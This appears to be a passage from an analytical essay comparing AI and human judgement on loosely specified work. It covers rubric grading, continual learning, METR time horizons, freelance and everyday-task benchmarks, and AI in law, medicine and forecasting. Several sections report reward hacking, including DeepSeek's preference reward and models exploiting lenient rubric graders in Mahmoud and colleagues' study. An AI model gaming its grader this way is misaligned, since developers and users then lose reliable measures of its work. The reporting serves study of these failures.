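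Part of that gain may come from learning what AI judges prefer. An AI judge also scores ArenaHard, and the earlier model had compared answers using ArenaHard's prompt format. DeepSeek limited the preference reward to the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because longer training with it led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. DeepSeek concluded that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing.

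A rubric gives the grader more guidance by listing what a good answer should contain and how many points each item is worth. The reward is the points earned divided by the points available. A rubric for the ward might give three points for discussing ambulance journeys, three for staffing, two for alternatives to closure and two for the views of local families. A careful paper that covers only journeys and staffing would earn 6 out of 10, while a rambling paper that mentions all four topics would earn 10, even if it got the length of the journey wrong.

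In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found this kind of failure in practice. They trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong AI grader. A panel of three leading models then checked the grading and compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
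| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Newly earned points that the whole panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Newly earned points that the whole panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |
| Change in overall quality on a 7-point scale, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
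| Change in overall quality on a 7-point scale, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, but far fewer. Both gave credit when an answer met only half of a requirement, implied a point without making it, or just touched on the right topic.

Quality fell even with the strong grader, and grading mistakes can't fully explain that. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when ignoring the rubric and judging the answers as a whole. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because about 90% of the rubric's points were for including something and only about 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Even a rubric that lists everything an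 answer should mention can't list every way the answer could mislead.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which combining checked answers with rubric scores worked better than using either alone. *Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes a grader that uses general principles to compare answers in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. It also describes models that grade their own answers. This removes the need for an outside judge, but a model that overlooks the bus company's bankruptcy when writing a plan will probably overlook it again when grading the plan.

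Training can work without a checker, as it did for open-ended chat in the experiments by Yin and colleagues. For the ward, experienced managers could grade plans without time pressure and without knowing who wrote them. If they largely agreed, a reward model could learn from their grades. If they disagreed about nearly every pair of plans, training would have no clear target, but it would also be hard to say what "matching human judgement" meant.

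### Six months in the job

A new hospital manager learns on the job which consultants get on, which figures in the monthly report are unreliable, and who the town trusts. Patel notes that people often say new employees don't become net productive for six months or more. A language model usually doesn't learn on the job in this way. As *How we teach AI models* explains, conversations don't change what a released model knows, so someone has to write down anything it should remember. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which reflected this limitation.

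Many people regard continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience without losing earlier skills, as a main obstacle to AGI. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that companies were paying to train models in skills such as using Excel one at a time, which he thought would have little point if a system that learned like a person were close. But companies might do it anyway, since they pay for the training once and can then sell the skill to millions of customers. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel about the importance of continual learning, while Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has been more optimistic.

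The obvious solution is to keep adjusting the weights after release. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which changes that help with a new task damage the patterns that supported old ones. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to prevent it, such as mixing in old examples or protecting the weights that matter most for earlier skills. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers causes less forgetting than training it to copy people's answers. Some apparent forgetting can be reversed, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it properly.

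Weight updates also tend to need a lot of data. The programming tool Cursor updates one of its models from what users accept or reject, but that model learns one narrow skill from more than 400 million requests a day, which is more examples than one hospital could ever supply.

A model could instead keep its whole working history in its context, the text it can draw on while answering. Patel reports that Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, needs about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token, or fragment of text. If a manager takes in 50,000 tokens of reading and conversation a day, six months of work comes to about 6 million tokens, which would need about 2 terabytes. Newer designs compress this memory, but models tend to do worse with very long contexts.

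Most systems therefore rely on notes. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models learn this way, using 20 text games invented with strange hidden rules. In one game, players get promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch. Each player had five or ten rounds to work out a game, and the models could keep records between rounds but couldn't change their weights.

| Player | Best round | Average of all rounds | Improvement per round |
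| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best human | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Top three humans | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.3 |

Opus 5.5 had a higher average than the best human, but the human improved faster and reached a higher peak. The comparison favours the humans because the researchers selected the people with the highest peaks. Memory made a large difference. Another model, Kimi K3, averaged 31.9 without memory of earlier rounds and 48.0 with a full record of them.

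For Kimi K3, full records also worked better than summaries of the lessons learned, though for Claude Opus 5 some kinds of summary did slightly better. A summary can preserve a mistake. For example, in a game about combining ingredients to make gems, an agent responded to one failure by writing itself a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. People varied their strategies more than agents did and repeated themselves less.

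Learning at work is harder to measure. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of 120 professional jobs, each with five linked assignments that get harder. To reach the next assignment, an agent has to meet every item on a checklist averaging 27 items. With one chance to revise its work on each assignment, the best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments and all five in 23.3% of the jobs.

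A system with a fixed 75% chance of passing each assignment would finish five in a row about 24% of the time, so the 23.3% need not mean a failure to build on experience. Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments and 70% of the fifth assignments it reached, although the jobs in which it got that far may have been easier. The exam can't separate learning from general competence unless someone reruns it with the agent's memory wiped between jobs, and it has no human scores for comparison.

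Notes do have the advantage of being easier to pass on than a manager's experience, much of which is lost when the manager leaves. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that what one model had stored was also useful to other models, so an organisation could share it with any of its agents.

Researchers are also trying to put lessons from experience into the weights. In on-policy self-distillation, which Patel describes, the original model learns to make the predictions that the same model makes after a long working session. This needs no checker, but it would preserve wrong lessons just as accurately as right ones. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model edited its own weights directly and raised its score on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model could test its edits against marked answers. Each session started from the original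 weights, so the gains didn't build up.

By late 2026, models could improve considerably over a series of similar attempts, but none of these experiments resembled six months in one job. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) described agents as unable to improve reliably over long deployments. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027, while *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning by updating a model's weights may be closer than most people assume.

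Current models' weak continual learning is a good reason to doubt that they can replace a long-serving manager. It gives little support to the claim that matching human judgement requires artificial general intelligence, because narrow systems can also learn continually. The hospital could update its readmission formula every month with data from the latest patients, and the formula would still only predict readmissions.

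### When experience makes people good judges

The arguments from training assume that people do learn good judgement from experience. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when this happens in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, while Klein studied experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds. They had expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

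- The environment must be regular, with stable links between signs that people can notice and what happens next.
- The expert must have had the chance to learn these links, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses who care for premature babies can meet both conditions, and some can spot an infection before blood tests detect it. People who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts don't meet the first, because the available signs predict the outcome so poorly. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can feel just as sure of an intuition when neither condition holds.

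In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth drew a related distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, so people learn the right lessons from experience. In a wicked one, feedback is missing, late or misleading, and experience can make their judgement worse. Hogarth's best-known example is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who seemed unusually good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself.

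The midwife who notices that a woman has gone too quiet works in a fairly kind environment, because she attends many births and usually learns within hours whether her worry was justified. The chief executive deciding whether to close the ward works in a wicked one. Few chief executives close more than one or two maternity wards in a career, and the results arrive late and are hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Acting on a belief can also make it come true. A chief executive who thinks small wards are doomed may stop recruiting for one, and if it fails when the remaining staff leave, the failure will seem to confirm the belief.

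Like human expertise, training a model with verifiable rewards requires regular patterns and quick, clear feedback. Where a model has no good training signal, people often haven't had one either, so their judgement may be easy to match. For example, most of the volunteers in Grisogono's review failed to manage their simulated worlds.

Despite the resemblance, DeepSeek's model needed millions of answers, while a person can learn a lot from fifty cases. A manager who has led fifty difficult negotiations, and found out within weeks how each one went, has enough feedback to become skilled, but far too little to train a model in the usual way. The argument from training is strongest for skills like this, where feedback is good but scarce. It is weaker for rare decisions with slow results, because people learn little from those too. An experienced manager who makes such decisions may still be very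 good at parts of the job that give quick feedback, such as noticing when a meeting is about to go wrong.

### Limits that would apply to any forecaster

Some of the difficulty lies in the world and would remain for a perfect learner. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, there is a 70% chance that the town's births will keep falling. One common way to score a forecast is to take the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected error is:

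p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part depends only on the true chance, p. When p is 0.7, this part is 0.21, and no forecaster can get below that on average. The second part measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. A manager who says 80% has an expected error of 0.22, so a perfect forecaster, AGI or not, could improve on the manager by only 0.01. Such small differences are hard to detect, which is why forecasting tournaments compare people over many questions.

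Brenner argues that political events are harder to predict than the weather because people react to predictions and the weather doesn't. A government that learns of a rival's forecast, for example, can change its plans. The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it publishes a forecast that the ward will close within five years, some couples will book elsewhere and some midwives will look for other jobs, so publishing the forecast may make it come true.

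Brenner also gives cases in which better prediction would not have been enough, because military leaders would still have had to take it seriously. In 1973, Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt wouldn't cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. In 1941, senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought the idea too improbable.

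Unpredictability limits forecasts more than it limits decisions. Kahneman and Klein observed that skill still helps in poker and warfare, though both are highly uncertain, because good moves reliably improve the odds. The hospital's managers can likewise choose a plan that works tolerably well whether births fall or recover. One decision-maker can therefore choose better than another without predicting the future more accurately. But a poker player's skill shows up over thousands of hands, and the hospital will make this decision only once.

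## How AI agents perform on loosely specified work

If automatic checks drive progress in AI, agents should do best on tasks with clear goals and fall further behind people as the goals get vaguer. The ideal experiment would take one job, gradually loosen the instructions, and compare agents with people at each step. Existing tests only approximate this, by rating how messy tasks are or by asking people to judge finished work.

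### The length of task an agent can finish

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it using 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest tasks, picking out a particular type of file from a list of four, takes three seconds. Another, writing a program that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. Professionals attempted most of the tasks first, and the length of each of those tasks is an average of their successful times.

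Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and h is the model's horizon. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%, so a model has an even chance of success when t equals h. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those figures make β about 1 (with natural logarithms), which gives the model roughly a one-in-ten chance of completing an eight-hour task.

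A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster when they succeed. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

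The time horizons of AI agents have grown very quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. In January she had predicted that the leading model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she already thought her forecasts were too conservative. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, recent models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

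The figures have also become less precise, because METR began to run out of tasks that the best models failed. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

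A horizon also applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. One of the measure's creators at METR notes that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter. A week-long horizon in software therefore doesn't imply a week-long horizon in hospital management.

### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that often make real work messier than a test, such as unclear criteria for success, an unfamiliar situation, a resource that can run out, or a need to coordinate with others in real time. They scored each of the longer tasks by how many of these features it had. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, and the decision about the maternity ward would probably score near the top of that range.

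Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone predicted. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If that trend stayed linear, success at writing a research paper would be between 47 and 96 points below success at an average task of the same length. That extrapolation goes too far beyond the data to be reliable, but it gives some idea of how much the average test task leaves out.

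The rate of improvement is more encouraging. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates had risen by about 40 percentage points since the start of 2023 in both the messier and tidier halves. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier half was levelling off. If messiness were a barrier to current methods, success rates should have risen more slowly on that half.

But a program scored all of these tasks, including the messy ones. A task can have a changing environment and a limited budget and still have a definite test of success. The comparison is good evidence that agents can learn to cope with messy, unpredictable conditions, but much weaker evidence about work that nobody can write a program to score.

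To try to fill this gap, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Two of the tasks depended heavily on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

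Designing a useful test is close to what Roitblat means by framing a problem, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring. This makes the result more relevant to the precondition claim than any time horizon. But it is a single measurement, and a score of zero doesn't show whether the designs were nearly useful or hopeless, or whether they are improving.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't finished

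Another way to study loosely specified work is to change the scoring method. Automatic scoring of software usually means running tests, while holistic scoring means judging whether a competent person would accept the work. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 scored the same work both ways.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real improvements that the maintainers of two large open-source projects had already made, taking an average of 1.3 hours each. It had no access to the maintainers' tests, and its code passed all of those tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions as a maintainer would and found none good enough to add to the project without changes.

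Four of the 15 submissions had passed the maintainers' tests. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one still got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time it took to do the job from scratch. Anyone relying on the 38% would have greatly overestimated how much finished work the agent could do. METR thought this might help explain its finding that AI tools had slowed down experienced developers working on similar projects.

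None of the 15 submissions was acceptable, but even a true acceptance rate of 18% would give about a 5% chance of that result. The two projects also had unusually high standards, the staff who judged the work didn't maintain the projects, and the agent used a simple harness. Most of the faults were ordinary, and an instruction such as "add documentation" might have fixed them. That makes them less like failures of judgement, although a good employee wouldn't need the instruction.

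Much stronger models still fall short of an employer's standard. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of general capability.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Companies that build AI also use it, and their records cover tasks that weren't designed as tests. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often coding agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations using OpenAI's percentages and METR's formula, with the two groups of tasks treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

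| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, more than doubled in seven months. The 80% horizon hardly changed, so agents became little more reliable on short tasks. The 80% figures are less certain because they depend on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

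Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* bases a pessimistic argument on this sort of reliability. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

Part of the gap comes from comparing AI with different people. METR's times come mostly from skilled contractors who are new to the code, while OpenAI's tasks belong to researchers who know their own systems. When Kwa and colleagues compared the two kinds of worker on a few repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If the same were true at OpenAI, adjusting for this difference would shrink a 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold, but it wouldn't explain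 why the gap is growing.

In OpenAI's figures, too, success doesn't closely follow how structured the work is. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that they managed 69% on communication and 58% on analysis. Communication usually has vaguer standards than code, so if vagueness alone caused failure, agents should have done worse on communication. Perhaps communication tasks are easier, or perhaps their mistakes are harder to notice. TechRadar reports that work that looks complete can contain errors that take people a lot of time to correct.

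### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver a finished product. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The agent's score is the percentage of projects on which it meets that standard.

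The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These are holistic scores, and the top one rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. If the work required something that current methods couldn't learn at all, the top score would have stayed near zero.

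An agent could equal the freelancers with a score below 100%. If two equally good professionals did every project, each would sometimes do better work, and evaluators would judge the second's work at least as good as the first's on half or more of the projects. A score of 41.3% is therefore closer to human level than it looks, though the exact target depends on how often evaluators would rate two professionals' work as equally good.

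### Mathematics compared with office work

GPT-6 Astra's launch results seem to show a wide gap between structured and unstructured work. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* lists revisions to OpenAI's launch figures, but not to any of these three. The revised FrontierMath figure was for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

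The three percentages don't share a scale, however. On AutomationBench, small risks of error can add up over a long workflow. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete a 44-step workflow only 41% of the time (0.98^44 ≈ 0.41). So Astra could have scored 41.4% even if every workflow's goal had been perfectly clear. A low score may reflect long workflows, an unreliable agent or vague instructions, and readers can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

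Agents' Last Exam consists of 122 professional assignments that each take several steps. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI's comparisons on it use a measure that gives partial credit. The earlier Astra model scored 59.3%. If that score is on the same measure, the model may have fully completed fewer than 59% of the assignments. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher in November, 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2.

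By those margins, Fable 5.2 scored almost the same as the original Astra on Agents' Last Exam, but about twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. The comparison is rough because Fable's exam score left out nine of the tasks. Still, two tests meant to measure professional work can rank the same models quite differently, so neither is a general measure of how well a model handles loose instructions.

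### Needs that nobody wrote down

A vague brief leaves out things that any sensible person would consider. In ShellBench, a test built by several companies and the University of California, Berkeley, agents do everyday jobs with access to realistic emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of them out of date or fraudulent. UA.News reports in *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* that leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed on more than a third of attempts.

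In one task, agents failed to account for a child who needed collecting from school in 79.5% of attempts, far more often than most parents would. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts. About a tenth of the attempts that got the main result right still broke a safety requirement, so here too, checking only the main result would have passed work that a careful person would reject.

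GPT-6 Astra did best, but it completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three of its identical runs. One of Meta's models succeeded 56% of the time in one harness and 38.1% in another, so the surrounding software may have caused some of the failures.

Newer models aren't always better at working out what people want. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at understanding the user's request. Most of the reactions he collected were negative. These are users' impressions, not a controlled test. But he also thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, as one would expect from Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with rubrics.

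### A lasting gap or a lag?

Naam's figures and the ShellBench failures could mean that agents have a lasting weakness at unstructured work. Agents may instead be improving at unstructured work along the same path as at structured work, but with a later start. Scores from a single point in time would look similar in either case, so trends matter more here than the latest scores.

The trends suggest that AI agents' ability to do work with a loose brief but a recognisable finished product is lagging rather than stalled. Agents improved as fast on the messier half of METR's tasks as on the tidier half, and scores on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index rose from almost nothing to 41.3% in about a year. METR observed in 2025 that agents were making partial progress on documentation and code quality, and suggested that the gap could close if language models proved good enough at grading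 such work. Rewards from AI graders are imperfect, but the freelance scores suggest that developers have found some way to train for quality that a simple program can't check.

Reliability remains a weakness. The 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks barely changed while the 50% horizon more than doubled, and the best model in ShellBench was inconsistent even on identical tasks. A client can work around this by discarding the bad attempts, but only if the client can tell which ones are bad, and a hospital board reading a forty-page paper often can't. This weakness may shrink too, but seven months of OpenAI's data give little reason to expect that soon.

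There isn't yet a trend for tasks like designing a useful evaluation, where the worker has to decide what the job should be. If METR repeats that task with later models, a rise from zero would be more informative than another doubling of the time horizon.

### What a brief already settles

Nearly all of these tests begin after someone has decided that there is a job to do. A freelance client has already chosen a product, paid for it and accepted a professional's version. The hospital could commission useful work this way, such as a forecast of births, a map of ambulance journeys or a draft consultation paper. It could also commission a paper on whether to close the ward, and evaluators could judge whether it was as good as a consultant's. But they would be assessing its thoroughness and reasoning, and a persuasive paper could still recommend the wrong choice.

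METR's tasks are also self-contained, so that agents and people new to them can compete fairly. A hospital manager knows many things that aren't in any file, such as what an earlier board promised the town. An agent with the same records but without that history might do as well as a newly hired outsider and still be much worse than the manager. Giving agents years of emails and minutes would narrow the gap and also test whether they can find the one old promise that matters.

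The tests also mostly leave out other people. METR's time-horizon suite had no tasks that required an agent to deal with a person over several turns. One of its creators therefore says there is no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. It might mean that an agent could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it could do the whole job alone. Much of the work on the maternity ward would consist of repeated exchanges with people, as midwives and families objected to a plan and the managers decided which objections should change it.

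## How AI compares with expert judges, doctors, forecasters and researchers

Judges, doctors, forecasters and researchers all have to make some decisions that rules and data don't settle. Simple formulas beat professionals at predicting students' grades decades ago, so a high score in one of these fields doesn't by itself show that an AI has good judgement. How much it shows depends a lot on how far someone had structured the problem before giving it to the AI.

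### A war crimes appeal

In an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The judges and the model both worked from a prepared packet of the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion.

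The packets varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which was legally irrelevant, and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The portrayal influenced the judges, who were less bound by precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the portrayal, as law students had done in the same experiment.

Posner and Saran (*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025) tried to make the model behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

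Posner and Saran think this makes GPT-4o the worse judge. In their view, experienced judges depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result, and a model that decides as students do probably lacks that experience. This inference is shaky because professionals may be better judges than students overall but worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. To show whether the judges were using good judgement or being swayed by charm, the experiment would have needed a case in which following precedent was plainly unjust. It varied only whether the lower court had followed precedent and how appealing the defendant seemed, and a judge who is lenient towards appealing defendants will be harsher on an unappealing one with an equally good case.

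A real judge also has more options than the experiment offered. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, discussed the study with Rapoport, a law professor, in the ABI Journal in 2025. Norton said that if the law compels her to set a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it", but she might rule from the bench instead of writing an opinion, or add a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider. Before ruling, she warns the lawyers that they may regret the result and suggests that they settle. None of this would show up in a test that records only which side won.

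Posner and his collaborators later tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a question about which state's law should apply to a car accident. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models made none. But the researchers counted any departure from the law as an error. Some of the legal tests were flexible standards, so a judge who departed from the textbook answer may have been using discretion the standard allowed.

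Posner's explanation is that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, without access to the motives behind them. If so, other models should be formalist too. *JusticeAxis* (2026) tests that prediction by placing decisions between rigid rule-following and discretion with no legal basis. The table shows how often each model's decision was closest to a sound, a rigid or an ungrounded reference decision.

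| Model | Sound | Too rigid | Ungrounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with legal search | 80.5% | 18.0% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

The three open models erred more often through ungrounded discretion than through rigidity. Giving Qwen a tool for searching the law nearly eliminated its ungrounded decisions but made it slightly more rigid. Formalism therefore seems to depend on the model and its tools, and GPT-4o's behaviour is poor evidence of a permanent limit. But the benchmark can't show whether the models judge well in a deeper sense, because someone had to define a sound decision before scoring them.

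### Diagnosis, treatment and emergencies

Medicine is easier to score than law, because a diagnosis usually turns out to be right or wrong. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The solver starts with a short description of the patient and must ask questions and order tests to get further findings from a second model. A system built around OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, or 85.5% at its most accurate setting, while 21 practising physicians averaged 20%.

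The gap exaggerates the system's advantage in a real hospital, because the physicians had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines, and few general doctors would handle such rare cases alone. Still, the exercise was less structured than most medical tests because the system had to work out which facts to ask for, a skill that other models lacked in the interactive tasks of *AbductionBench*. The goal was still fixed, since every case had one confirmed diagnosis.

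Deciding how to treat a patient leaves more room for disagreement than naming a disease. In a randomised trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians five written cases with open-ended questions about what to do next. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it. This is good evidence that a model well short of AGI can match doctors on written management problems. But experts prepared both the cases and the scoring guide, so the scores reflect how closely answers matched those experts' views, and the trial did not measure patient outcomes.

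In February 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine published a much less favourable result from the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for the public. They tested how well it judged how urgently a patient should seek care (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026). They wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties, and three physicians set the right level of urgency for each one using guidelines from 56 medical societies (TechBriefly, 2026). The researchers ran every scenario under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race or lack of insurance, for a total of 960 interactions.

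ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies in a study, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. For example, it told patients with impending respiratory failure to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but the study's lead author, Ashwin Ramaswamy, said it struggled when the danger was less obvious. It also did well on moderate cases (NDTV, 2026), but its alerts for suicidal patients were inconsistent.

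Medical Economics reports that the tool's explanation sometimes recognised the warning signs even when its advice was to wait. In those cases the model detected the danger but chose the wrong response, which is a failure of judgement in the economists' sense. Suppose that sending home a patient with a real emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital. The patient should then go whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A model could estimate that chance correctly and still give bad advice if it behaved as though the threshold were 50%. If that is the main problem, developers could reduce it by lowering the threshold, though this would also cause more needless trips.

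The physicians in this study set the standard for judging the tool but weren't tested themselves, so the 52% can't be compared with how often a doctor or telephone nurse would make the same mistake. The tool was also weeks old at the time, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

### Forecasting tournaments

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a set of forecasts, so lower is better. When the benchmark began in 2024, the superforecasters clearly beat every model.

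The gap then shrank quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put it at 0.017 points, about a year's worth of progress, and projected parity for November 2026. Parity probably came a few months earlier than projected. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, is a group of models that split a question into smaller ones, search for recent information and combine their estimates.

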